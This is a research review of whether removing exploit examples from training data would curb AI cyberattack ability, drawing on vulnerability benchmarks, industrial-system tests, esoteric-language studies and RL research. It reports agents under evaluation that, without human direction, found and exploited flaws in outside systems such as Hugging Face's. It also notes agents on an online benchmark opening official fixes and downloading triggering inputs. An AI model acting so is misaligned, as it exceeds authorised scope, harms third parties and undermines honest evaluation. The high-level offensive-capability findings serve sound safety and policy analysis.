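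SEC-bench Pro is a weak test of how models handle new flaws or new code. Its software is well known and some of the security advisories it draws on date back to 2018, so GPT-5.5 may have read about many of the flaws. Lee and colleagues did not compare flaws from before and after the models' training cutoffs.

A late disclosure date does little to keep the details of a flaw from an agent that can search the web, as the agent in the 2024 GPT-4 study could. In early runs with internet access, GPT-5.5 solved 122 of the 137 kernel tasks. Records of these runs show agents opening the official fix for a flaw and, in one case, downloading the original triggering input. In the final runs, which were offline, GPT-5.5 solved 106. The difference isn't a clean measure of cheating, because Lee and colleagues also tightened the grading. The offline score is still high, so the model did not depend on finding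 the answer online.

The tighter grading made a big difference by itself. Some kernel flaws are dangerous because an ordinary user can trigger them. When every solution ran with administrator rights, GPT-5.5 appeared to solve 73 such tasks, but 49 of those solutions failed when run as an ordinary user. Lee and colleagues also applied CyberGym's scoring rule to their own tasks. Across all models, it rejected 204 of 464 correct solutions, often because the official fix had left a related crash in place.

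### Flaws that nobody had reported

The best evidence that models can find a flaw without having read about it is the zero-days they have found in real software. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a separate review by researchers at two universities and the US standards institute NIST, collects reports of such finds up to November 2026. It rates each system by how much work it left to a human and how often its results held up when a maintainer, vendor or independent reviewer checked them.

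In 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps that people had planned. By mid-2025, agents could find flaws in a given program and prove them real without human help. Around June 2025, bug bounty programmes judged 72 percent of 886 reports from an agent called XBOW to be genuine. In August 2025, a system for Android apps had 97 percent of its zero-days confirmed. By May 2026, independent firms had confirmed 90.6 percent of the 1,752 Claude Mythos Preview findings they assessed, some of them in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Open-weight models soon had similar results. In October 2026, 94.5 percent of the reports from an agent using DeepSeek V4 Pro on one production codebase proved correct.

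Agents have also fixed flaws unaided. Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. Fewer reports state how many of an agent's fixes proved correct. When Zhang and colleagues had two coding agents repair the contest's planted flaws, experts read the fixes that passed every automatic test and found that between 38 and 46 percent were wrong.

Models no longer depend on someone else's description to find flaws, as GPT-4 in a simple agent did in 2024. Newer models are stronger, and newer agents can try many ideas and run the program to test them.

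The review's percentages measure how many reported flaws were real, but no one knows how many flaws the agents missed. An agent that reports only the obvious cases could score very well. AI agents also did most of the review's searching and grading. Two of the authors agreed with them on 10 of 16 overall ratings in a first check, and on 15 of 16 after the authors had clarified the rules. The conclusion about finding flaws still looks solid. If only results with checkable details or independent confirmation count, the date at which agents could find flaws unaided is just two months later, August 2025 instead of June.

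These flaws had no public report for a model to memorise, so there is no need to search the training data for the answer. But the evidence is again about unseen flaws, mostly in software with public code. Lbath and colleagues report that, where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old were discovered 6 to 11 times as often in late 2026 as in 2025. Code that old has probably been in the training data of every recent model. The next section covers rare languages and industrial systems, where both the flaw and the code are unfamiliar.

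### Finding, triggering and exploiting

Almost all the evidence so far concerns finding or triggering a flaw. Filtering out exploit examples should matter most at the next stage, when the attacker turns a crash into control of the program, because that stage depends on techniques that ordinary programmers never use. There is much less evidence on how models handle that stage with unseen flaws.

Fang and colleagues concluded that exploiting a flaw is easier than finding one, but later work mostly suggests the opposite. Different targets probably explain the disagreement. Many attacks on a web application are short once the attacker knows where the flaw is. In a browser engine or a kernel, the attacker still has to get past several layers of protection after causing a crash. *ExploitBench* reports that eight public models routinely reached the flawed code in V8 and caused a crash, but did not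 routinely run code of the attacker's choice.

*ExploitGym* (2026) tests only the last stage of an attack, building the exploit. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret that it can reach only by running its own code without permission. Even Mythos Preview did this through the intended flaw in fewer than a fifth of the tasks. In SEC-bench Pro, GPT-5.5 triggered more than half of the flaws without being given a triggering input. The two sets of flaws differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that triggering a flaw is often easier than exploiting it.

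Even so, Lbath and colleagues describe how, in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating turned to outside systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, the agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in them. The AI company Hugging Face, one of the targets, and the evaluator METR both confirmed this. The incident shows that a frontier model can complete the whole sequence, from finding a flaw to exploiting it, without a prior example of the particular attack. But we can't tell from one incident how often agents try this and fail.

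The open-weight model GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six releases of Firefox using only information that was public when each release came out. On a benchmark of browser-engine flaws, it built complete exploits in 12 percent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 percent for Mythos Preview.

None of these results compares full exploits for flaws from before and after the training cutoff, as CyberGym does for crashes. If that comparison also showed no drop, a filter that removed only write-ups of individual attacks would probably achieve little. A filter that also removed general exploitation techniques might still achieve a lot, because an unfiltered model can use those techniques on new flaws.

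### New flaws of old kinds

Most new flaws are of known types. The 15 flaws in the 2024 study included database injection and cross-site scripting, where an attacker gets a website to run a script in another visitor's browser. Both were well known long before GPT-4. A model could therefore exploit a new flaw by recognising a familiar pattern in unfamiliar code. It would be drawing on earlier examples rather than reasoning from first principles, so removing those examples could still make it worse at exploiting new flaws.

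Older flaw-detection models show how pattern matching can fail. They were mostly small neural networks trained to label code as vulnerable or safe. *Deep Learning based Vulnerability Detection* (2020) took four methods with reported accuracy of up to 95 percent and tested them on code from the Chromium browser and Debian Linux. Even after retraining on real code, their performance was about 54 percent below the published results. The detectors had learned quirks of their training sets that had nothing to do with security. *Revisiting the Performance of Deep Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection on Realistic Datasets* (2024) ran a similar test on another four detectors and found even larger losses, with precision, the share of alarms that are correct, falling by as much as 95 percentage points.

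Early language models for code had the same trouble. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) retested them on PrimeVul, a cleaner and more realistic dataset, and they did poorly even after fine-tuning on it. According to *Security Is Relative* (2026), some models' F1 scores fell from above 0.60 to below 0.05. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed flaws and false alarms.

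Bad training data explains part of this. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025) found that models trained on most flaw datasets did poorly on a separate test of the 25 most dangerous flaw types. UniXcoder, a small model trained on a better-built dataset, scored 0.767 on that test, higher than the 0.584 it scored on held-out data from its own training set. So even a small model can apply what it learned to other code if its training examples are good.

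The performance of the agents in CyberGym did not collapse on new flaws as that of these detectors did on new code. Besides reasoning better, the agents can run the program to check whether they were right, whereas a detector gets no feedback when it has learned the wrong pattern.

*VulnLLM-R* (2025) tested transfer more directly by leaving whole types of flaw out of the training of a detector that learned to reason step by step before answering. The detector's F1 score on the missing types was 0.719 in Python, compared with 0.723 overall, and 0.776 in C, compared with 0.737 overall. It also scored 0.870 on Java, a language absent from this training. A version without the reasoning training lost 38 percent of its score on the missing types in Python and 13 percent in C.

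This favours reasoning over matching close examples, but the missing types were missing only from fine-tuning. The underlying model's pretraining data presumably covered them, and Java too. The reasoning training may have taught the model to use what it had learned in pretraining, which could also explain Kimi K3.1 Pro's improvement. Java may also have been an easier test, since the model scored higher on it than on the languages it had trained on.

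Familiar patterns help models with some classes of flaw more than others. In CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 to 25 percent of tasks for each of the ten most common types of crash, and no type stood out, but all ten were memory errors. *VULPO* (2025) compared a wider range of flaws and found that language models did fairly well on unchecked copying into memory and on integer overflow, where a number grows too large for the space reserved for it. Both flaws leave recognisable traces in the code. All the models did poorly on improper access control, where a program lets people do things they shouldn't be allowed to do.

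Access control flaws fit poorly with both pictures of how models attack. They are common, so a lack of examples probably isn't the problem. The code may look normal, and whether it is wrong depends on what the owner intended. In the electricity company's billing program from the first section, the code might contain no rule against one customer opening another's record. Once someone notices the missing check, requesting the record may be enough to exploit it, so removing every exploit example from the training data would take away little that an attacker needs here.

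Researchers can also look for transfer by testing models on rare flaw types. *VulInstruct* (2025) ranked 62 types by frequency in its test data, where the rarer half made up only 8.3 percent of the vulnerable samples. Giving a model written security rules to reason from improved detection in both halves, and the paper interprets the gain on rare types as transfer from common ones. *RESCUE* (2025) found a similar effect for writing secure code. Looking up security knowledge helped models most with flaw types that the knowledge base covered, but it also raised their scores by an average of 3.9 points on those the knowledge base did not cover.

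*RESCUE* gives a reason for this. Many flaw types with different names, such as the several kinds of buffer overflow, have similar structures, so knowledge of one helps with the others. This makes it hard to create a truly new class of flaw for a test, and just as hard to filter an existing class out of training data. A developer who deleted every document about one kind of overflow would leave the same idea in documents about the rest. To test the injection example from the first section, researchers would have to remove that whole family of attacks from pretraining data, which none of these studies did.

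## Rare languages, industrial systems and other software with little public data

Almost all the new flaws that models have found were in well-known programs written in common languages. Obscure software, such as a bank's decades-old in-house programs or the code inside pumps and relays, hardly appears in training data.

Outsiders seldom review such software, and its owners often can't fix it quickly. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*, reports that many operators of critical services lack staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their equipment can interrupt those services. Some of this equipment is so sensitive to unexpected traffic that even a failed attack could disrupt it.

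### Languages that hardly anyone uses

Private software is hard to use in a published test, because publishing the test would make the software public. Some researchers instead use esoteric programming languages, which were invented as jokes or puzzles and are almost never used for real work. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five, including Brainfuck, Whitespace and Shakespeare. Brainfuck has only eight commands, Whitespace programs contain only spaces, tabs and line breaks, and Shakespeare programs read like the script of a play. On the code-hosting site GitHub, 684,596 projects were labelled "Python", compared with 2,028 labelled "Brainfuck" and 11 labelled "Shakespeare".

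Each model attempted the same 80 short problems in every language. The problems ranged from adding two numbers to textbook algorithms, and a program counted only if it passed all six tests. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript. When models had documentation for the esoteric languages but couldn't run code, none solved more than 6.2 percent of the problems in any of them. All the successes were among the 20 easiest problems.

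Worked examples and repeated attempts hardly helped. Adding three solved programs to the prompt raised scores by an average of 0.8 percentage points. In Befunge-98, a language whose programs run across a grid, GPT-5.4 solved 5 percent of the problems in one attempt and 8.8 percent in eight. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of solving any given problem, it would have solved about 34 percent in eight attempts, so it could not solve most of the problems however often it guessed. It reached 11.2 percent when it could see what its program did and revise the program up to five times.

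Sharma and Chopra concluded that the models lacked basic familiarity with the languages, and that better ways of revising code would not make up for this. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), a follow-up three months later, suggests otherwise. It tested coding agents on four of the five languages. The agents could edit files, run programs without limit, submit up to three answers per problem and reuse code from earlier problems. The table shows GPT-5.4's scores from both studies at its highest reasoning setting.

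| Language | GitHub projects | Documentation only | Up to five revisions | Agent with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 2.5% | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 2.5% | 11.2% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 had the same training in every column, so the improvement came from what it could do while it worked.

When working in the unfamiliar languages Brainfuck and Befunge-98, the strongest agents mostly wrote Python programs to generate the code instead of writing it directly. When the researchers forbade this, GPT-5.4's Brainfuck score fell from 98.8 to about 36 percent, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80 to about 34 percent. An agent facing an obscure industrial controller might also fall back on a language it knows, by writing Python to communicate with the controller.

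Weaker agents scored much lower with the same tools. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released about nine months before K3.1 Pro, averaged 11.3 percent across the four languages, compared with 86.9 percent for Opus 4.6. On the familiar Python projects of SWE-bench Verified, the two models scored less than three points apart. Extra chances to run code helped Opus 4.6 but barely helped the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

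The follow-up also tested what kind of help weaker agents need. Sharma and colleagues first gave them written advice based on the strongest agents' methods, then added working helper code that contained no solutions. On Brainfuck, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 problems with or without the advice, and 64 once the code was added. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 8 with the advice and to 53 with the code. Haiku 4.5 never solved more than 7. If hacking is similar, removing working attack tools from training data would matter more than removing articles about attacks, and mainly for models of middling ability. But the agents received this code in context, and an attacker could supply tools in the same way.

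Esoteric languages are only a rough substitute for in-house software. Their rules are public, anyone can download the program that runs their code, and the models may have seen some of that code in training. A company's private language may run only on the company's own machines. But most in-house software uses an ordinary language or a close relative of one, which should make it easier for models. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages* tested models on four other esoteric languages and found that documentation and a few examples let them write some correct code, though far less than in common languages. For Pyth, one of the four, examples raised accuracy from 16.7 to 30.8 percent, a gain Sharma and Chopra attribute to Pyth's similarity to Python.

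### Learning a language from one grammar book

Experiments with human languages show how models perform when they have documentation but cannot test anything. Kalamang is a language of eastern Indonesia with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence online. The benchmark Machine Translation from One Book showed that models could translate between Kalamang and English to some extent after reading a single grammar book. This looked like good evidence that a model can learn an unfamiliar system from its manual.

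A grammar book explains a language's rules and gives many example sentences with translations. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) separated the two and found that almost all the improvement in translation came from the example sentences. Grammatical information was more useful for tasks about grammar itself, such as judging whether a sentence is correct.

The manual for an industrial controller is mostly explanation, so if learning software were like learning Kalamang, the manual would be of little use without sample programs or recordings of normal traffic. But a filter for exploit examples would leave those in the training data, because they show ordinary use. A model can also run a program and see what happens, which it could not do with Kalamang. In the tests with esoteric languages, running code helped far more than either documentation or examples.

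### Industrial equipment

Operational technology (OT) refers to the computers that control physical machinery, and information technology (IT) to those of an ordinary office network. An attacker usually has to get through the IT network to reach the OT. AISI's industrial cyber range, Cooling Tower, contains both. Claude Mythos Preview could not complete the range in April 2026. It got stuck on the IT sections, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, so its failure is not evidence that it was bad at attacking industrial equipment. GPT-5.5 did not complete the range either, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

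Soon afterwards, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes this as the first time any model had completed it. The model therefore completed the industrial part at least three times, though AISI does not report where the other seven attempts stopped. The range had no active defenders, and the attacker started with access to the network.

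*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on real equipment. The consulting firm Booz Allen built an isolated copy of a factory network with hundreds of devices, including working controllers and a robotic arm. It told the AI models which parts of the network to work in, but gave them no code, engineering documents or guidance on industrial systems. The models achieved all eight goals the firm set, and in the last test one took control of the arm and moved it. A person had to approve each physical action. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network into the control zone.

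The models learned much of what they needed by watching and testing the equipment. One noticed that a protective relay, which cuts the power when it senses an electrical fault, kept trying to contact a device that never responded, and worked out how an attacker could exploit this. Another edited the wrong copy of an operator's screen, saw that nothing had changed, and looked for the right one.

Most of the attacks relied on the devices' own protocols and default passwords. A model can learn about both from manuals and engineering guides, which a filter for exploit examples would leave in place. The models also matched devices to known weaknesses and wrote working exploits. A filter might have made them worse at this, but it is unclear how many of the eight goals depended on those steps. The equipment may also have been familiar to the models, since manufacturers publish manuals for many commercial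 controllers. A controller designed for a single plant would be a harder test.

The security company Dragos reported a similar pattern in a real intrusion in May 2026. The attacker used commercial AI, mostly Claude, to map the networks of several Mexican government organisations, and the AI identified a water-sector system as a route to industrial equipment. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. The AI didn't build a new exploit, but it reduced the time and expertise needed to find the target and plan the approach.

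Not every strong model does well at this. Sabin describes tests by another security company, Frenos, which gave ten models information about industrial targets and asked them to plan attacks. Three models produced a successful plan in roughly 90 percent of attempts, but three others that Frenos also considered frontier models did so in only 17.9 to 31.9 percent. Among open-weight models, the best foreign one scored 36.2 percent and the best American one 5.2 percent. Frenos tested only the plans, and one of its founders said better supporting software could have improved the results.

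### In-house systems and programs without source code

An attacker often has no source code and must work from the binary, the machine instructions compiled from that code. Compiling usually discards the comments and many of the names in the source code, so the attacker has to infer what each part of the program is for, a process called reverse engineering. The binary still determines everything the program does, and if it runs on a common type of processor, an agent with suitable tools can learn a good deal about the program.

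AISI's collection of 95 shorter security tasks includes reverse engineering, website attacks and cryptography attacks. According to Digital Watch, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 percent of the expert-level tasks on average. Six of AISI's tasks would take a human expert at least eight hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, and GPT-5.5 did the same once AISI removed a limit on how much text it could process. These results suggest that the models are good at reverse engineering, but AISI does not report scores for it separately. The tasks are also self-contained exercises designed to have a solution, which makes them easier than reverse engineering the undocumented software inside an old pump.

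The most direct evidence on in-house systems comes from AISI, which reports that several models found and exploited critical, previously unknown flaws in its own live systems. The flaws included mistakes in access control, configuration and user privileges, and the most capable models combined several of them to reach data they had no permission to see. Reading the source code produced the most reports of serious flaws but also the most noise. The models had presumably never seen how AISI had set up these systems, but the components may well have been ordinary.

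Knowing what the owner intended is still hard, as with the electricity company's billing program. *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of using models to scan UK government code, found that the best results relied heavily on human experts to break the problem down and identify the wider context.

### Three causes of failure

An agent may fail on a rare system because it learned nothing about the system in training, cannot read the system's documents or observe its behaviour, or reasons too poorly to use the information it has. Removing exploit examples affects these causes differently.

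| Cause of failure | What would help | Effect of removing exploit examples |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge of the system from training | Manuals, source code or a chance to experiment | Small, unless attack write-ups are the main public source on the system |
| No access to its documents or behaviour | A copy of the program or a connection to the device | None |
| Weak reasoning | A stronger model or better tools | Probably small, unless practice on hacking tasks had improved the model's reasoning |

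The tests with esoteric languages separate these causes fairly well. GPT-5.4 knew too little about the languages to write programs in them from documentation, but it succeeded once it could run code freely. Haiku 4.5 had the same access and still failed, probably because its reasoning was too weak. Weak reasoning may also explain the low scores in the Frenos test, since the models were given information about their targets. But Frenos did not name the models, and some of them may have refused to plan attacks or known less about industrial equipment.

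The exception for attack write-ups could matter in practice because some manufacturers publish almost nothing about how their devices communicate. The best public description of a device may come from a security researcher who took it apart and explained how to attack it. A filter that removed this write-up would also remove most of what the model could have learned about the device. The model would lose less about Linux, which thousands of other documents describe. In this way, filtering could give unfamiliar software the extra protection that supporters of filtering expect, at least until an agent can study the device itself.

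The effect of losing knowledge of attack methods depends on the target. An agent needs little of this knowledge if it finds a default password on a water controller, but it needs more to exploit a memory error in the controller's own software, and it could not learn how just by watching the device. None of these tests compared filtered and unfiltered models.

### Does obscurity still protect these systems?

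The traditional view is that rare systems are protected because few people understand them. *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) reports that attacking industrial systems took expertise and effort that often discouraged hackers. This view has some merit, since a criminal who can attack a thousand similar office networks has little reason to spend months learning about one type of pump.

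But this protection depended on attacks needing a lot of human attention, and agents need much less of it. In Booz Allen's test, a single run combined research, exploit writing and troubleshooting that used to take several specialists days. Owners also can't rely on extra security controls to stop the best models, since two of them have now solved AISI's hardened Zero Energy range.

Obscurity still protects against weaker models, such as those that failed with esoteric languages even when they had good tools. It also helps when an agent can't experiment safely. A failed Brainfuck program does no harm, but a wrong command to a live turbine may stop it and alert the staff. An attacker who could buy the same turbine controller could practise on it in private, while one attacking a company's only copy of a billing program would have to learn on the real system.

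The evidence therefore suggests that capable agents can learn rare systems on the spot if they can interact with them. Cutting off an obscure controller from the rest of the network will probably protect it better than its obscurity does, because an agent that can't reach the controller can't learn from its behaviour.

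## Experiments on working out what was left out of training

An agent can learn how an unfamiliar device behaves by testing it. But if the idea behind an attack has been filtered out of its training data, the agent also has to come up with that idea, and testing the device may not suggest it. Several groups have used harmless topics to study whether models can recover facts or skills missing from their training data.

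### Naming a city from its distances

A filter can delete every document that states a fact and still leave others that hint at it. Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model can put such hints together. In one experiment, they hid the identity of a city:

1. The researchers chose five large cities, including Paris and Tokyo, and gave each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris.
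2. For each city, they generated about 5,000 short training examples giving its distance or direction from places the model knew. These places were all at least 2,000 kilometres away. The researchers added random errors to the distances so that the model could not match them to figures it had memorised.
3. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the examples, going through them once.
4. They then asked questions such as "What is City 50337?" The prompt contained no distances, and the model had to answer without reasoning in writing.

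No single example identified the city. The distance to Sydney, for instance, only places it somewhere on a circle around Sydney. Yet the fine-tuned models named the right city 56 percent of the time, averaged over ten training runs. They could also use what they had inferred. When asked which food people commonly eat there, with dishes from neighbouring countries as the alternatives, they gave the right answer a probability of 57 percent.

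Another task used simple arithmetic functions instead of cities. Each training example showed one function's output for one input, with the function identified by a random six-letter name. GPT-3.5 could then write out the definitions of most of the simple functions, such as *x* + 14, and even *x* + 883, which can't have been common in its pretraining data. It could also work backwards from an output to the input. But it struggled with functions that both multiply and add, and it was barely better than the baseline at applying one function after another.

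The models also scored low, though above the baseline, when the hidden functions had no names. In this version, each example used one of two functions without indicating which, and the models later had to pick the right pair from a list. Real training data is more like this version, because nothing in it labels what a filter removed.

In the city task, GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there. It lacked only the link between Paris and a label, and thousands of examples pointed to that link. The software equivalent would be recognising a well-known type of flaw from scattered descriptions that never name it. A model trained without any text about injection attacks would have a much harder problem, comparable to doing the city task without any training data about Paris.

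Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to recover dangerous knowledge this way, because that would take more complex inferences from messier data. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried with both, which suggested the ability might grow with scale.

They also tried putting up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. This worked less well, and it essentially failed on the task of identifying cities. But the model again could not reason in writing. A current agent given the same list of distances could probably write a short program to find the city, so the result is weak evidence of what models can now infer from information in their prompts.

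### Later work, and a surprise about size

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies a related ability of models to use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. It also cites experiments in which models fine-tuned to behave in a certain way could describe that behaviour when asked.

Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, studied the question in pretraining rather than fine-tuning. They continued the pretraining of several open models on ordinary text mixed with invented facts, which made up about 2 to 4 percent of the tokens. The facts described eight things that don't exist, so the models could not have read about them elsewhere. The eight formed a family tree in which close relatives shared more properties. The researchers then stated one extra property for a single member but never for its closest relative.

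The models learned to predict the extra property in the close relative more strongly than the properties of distant members. This preference disappeared when the researchers removed the shared properties, which were the only sign of which things were related. It also disappeared once the invented facts stopped appearing in the training text.

For software, this suggests that a filter may achieve little if it removes attacks on one type of program but keeps attacks on similar types, because the model can apply what it learns from those to the missing type. How far it can do so is uncertain. Sobotka and colleagues measured shifts in probability, which may be too small to produce a correct answer. The protein models described earlier made up for only part of what they lost when a virus family was missing from their training data.

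Surprisingly, larger models extended properties to relatives less strongly than smaller ones did when trained on the same amount of invented text. This held across one series of models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and between models of 1 billion and 7 billion in another. Sobotka and colleagues suspect that large models memorise individual facts so quickly that they have little need to learn the pattern behind them. In support of this, larger models did memorise the facts faster.

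This seems to contradict GPT-4's better results, but it may not. Sobotka and colleagues also found that models extended properties more strongly if they had received more pretraining, and GPT-4 presumably had more pretraining than GPT-3.5 as well as more parameters. The tasks were also very different. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a bigger model will automatically fill the gaps a filter leaves, although none of the models in the study had more than 7 billion parameters.

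### Models trained on text from before computers

The gap is much larger when a model's training text predates a whole technology. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They asked, among other things, whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers can learn to program.

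They gave a series of such models a standard test of short Python problems. Each prompt included a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at every problem. Every correct solution was either a one-line program, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the function and changed a plus sign to a minus sign.

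Levine and colleagues think this success suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, since books from before 1931 contain plenty of algebra and some discussion of ciphers. But the encoding function contained almost the entire answer.

For comparison, the researchers trained "modern twins" with the same architecture on web text, which includes code. The twins did far better at Python. The old-text models' scores rose slowly but steadily with scale.

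The twins' training texts differ in quality as well as in whether they cover computers. Software often misread scans of the old books and newspapers. In controlled experiments, models learned only 30 percent as efficiently from such text as from versions transcribed by hand. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. However, talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and number tasks, so these errors probably don't explain most of the gap in programming.

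Unfamiliar modern English may also handicap models trained on old text. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) rewrote part of a common-sense test in the style of the 1800s. Two of these models scored about 4 points higher on the rewritten version, but talkie's score hardly changed, so modern wording was probably not a big obstacle for it.

### Had later text leaked in?

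The researchers filtered talkie's training data for anachronisms, but some later text still got in. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list laws from his New Deal. According to Levine and colleagues, the 13-billion-parameter version can also give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. They say such leaks commonly come from misdated documents and from old books with modern introductions or footnotes.

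Luo and colleagues measured the leakage by asking an instruction-following version of talkie questions about historical events, 719 from before its cutoff and 1,025 from after it. Under a strict rule that required the correct year and real knowledge of the event, it answered 34.5 percent of the earlier questions correctly and none of the later ones. Under a looser rule that ignored the year, it answered 53.3 percent of the earlier questions correctly and 0.9 percent of the later ones, or about nine events.

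The true leakage may be higher, because talkie often can't recall events that its training data probably covered. If it recalls leaked events about as often as earlier ones, its training data would cover roughly 1.7 percent of the later events (0.9 / 53.3). Leaked events probably appear in fewer documents and are harder to recall, which would make the share higher still.

Luo and colleagues also found leaks in their own model, TypewriterLM, which has a cutoff of 1913. They traced two of its answers, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running publications. The library catalogue gave only the year each series began, so volumes from decades later passed the date filter.

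This is a warning for anyone filtering exploit examples, because a text's date is far easier to check than whether it teaches an attack, and determined researchers still let later material through. The few leaked pages about the United Nations could not have helped talkie with the Python test. Nobody has shown that text on programming leaked in too, and talkie's very simple solutions suggest that little or none did.

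### What happens when someone puts the code back

In *talkie-1930-coder*, a developer known as ricdomolm fine-tuned talkie on 100,000 records of agents working on software tasks. The resulting model fixed an average of 20 out of 446 real software bugs, or 4.48 percent. With the same fine-tuning, the modern twin fixed 5.75 percent, a gap only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs.

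The fine-tuned model learned to program from the new training data rather than inferring how. But the result suggests that a model can miss an entire field in pretraining and, after later training on enough examples, nearly catch up with a twin whose pretraining included it. The scores on the bug-fixing test were so low, though, that they could easily hide a larger difference in skill. Strong current models fix most of the bugs in tests of this kind. The protein models recovered similarly after researchers trained them on the viral sequences they had missed.

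The original talkie's failure at Python is weak evidence that filtering works against exploits, because its training data lacked far more than any hacking filter would remove, including software itself. A coding model trained without exploit examples would still have learned about programming languages, operating systems and common bugs. It would also be much stronger than talkie, and it could run its programs and correct them, which greatly improved results in the tests with esoteric languages.

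Levine and colleagues propose testing whether models trained only on old text can arrive at inventions from just after their cutoff, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the theoretical computer that Alan Turing described in 1936. This would come closer to the question because much of the knowledge needed for those inventions was already in print, just as a filtered coding model would know most of what it needs for an attack. They have not yet reported any results.

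### Learning from reward without human examples

A model can also acquire a skill through RL, and the early successes came in games. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits AlphaGo with showing the power of combining deep learning, RL, search and self-play, in which a program plays against itself. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, after learning partly from games between human experts. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, started with only the rules and won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten Lee.

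AlphaGo Zero had no human strategy to copy, but it had exact rules, a clear winner in every game and the ability to play millions of games. Self-play also kept the difficulty at the right level, because a beginner that plays itself wins half the time and so always has successes to learn from. A well-protected program, however, doesn't become easier to attack when the attacker is a novice.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) applied self-play to code. A single language model invents programming tasks and then tries to solve them. In each task, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Running the code shows whether the answer is right, so nobody has to write tasks or solutions. Over time, the model learns to set itself tasks near the limit of its ability. The "zero" in the title means only that this stage of training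 used no human-written practice problems. The model had already learned to program in pretraining.

Training with an automatic check allows a model to discover new methods because the check tests only the result. The model becomes more likely to reuse any method that passes, including one that no person has written down. Training on human examples instead rewards the model for resembling them.

But the model first has to succeed by accident, which may be extremely unlikely if a task needs many correct steps. Partial feedback can make an otherwise hopeless search easy. For example, a padlock with ten wheels and five positions on each has about 9.8 million combinations, but if every wheel clicks when it reaches the right position, anyone can open the lock in at most 50 tries.

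A model writing exploits gets partial feedback, such as crashes, and a clear final check, so in principle it could learn to write them through RL without seeing any examples, unless the developer also removed the security tasks from RL, as Moonshot did. But the steps between a crash and full control may give little feedback, and none of these experiments shows how far a model could get on its own.

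### Does RL add new abilities?

Many researchers doubt that RL teaches language models much that is new. To test this, they compare an RL-trained model with the base model it came from and give both many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* attempts is

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

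A model with a 1 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 47 percent chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. RL might raise the chance per attempt to 50 percent. If the base model can solve the same problems given enough attempts, RL has only made it more reliable, even though the gain would look like a new ability on an ordinary benchmark.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) concluded that models trained by RL with automatic checks stayed within the limits of their base models and showed no fundamentally new ways of reasoning. In some cases, they solved a narrower range of problems than the base model could solve with many attempts.

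*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) found the same pattern in a small mathematics model. It examined 29 school-level problems that the RL-trained model got right but the base model got wrong with its most likely answer. When sampled repeatedly, the base model was right 23.5 percent of the time on average, and it solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts. This is fairly convincing evidence for such problems, but 29 cases are too few to rule out that the base model is unable to solve up to about 10 percent of all the problems that RL fixed.

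The same paper also has contrary evidence. Much of the gain from a short period of RL came from learning to present answers in the required format. But when the researchers trained for another 2,000 steps after progress seemed to have stopped, accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent, even under a lenient formatting rule. They consider this a modest but real improvement in reasoning.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can take a model past the point where ordinary RL tends to get stuck. In ordinary RL, a model learns from its successful attempts, so it learns nothing from problems it never solves, and those are the problems that require new ways of reasoning. With a curriculum, solving one problem may teach the model a step that gives it its first small chance of solving a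 harder one.

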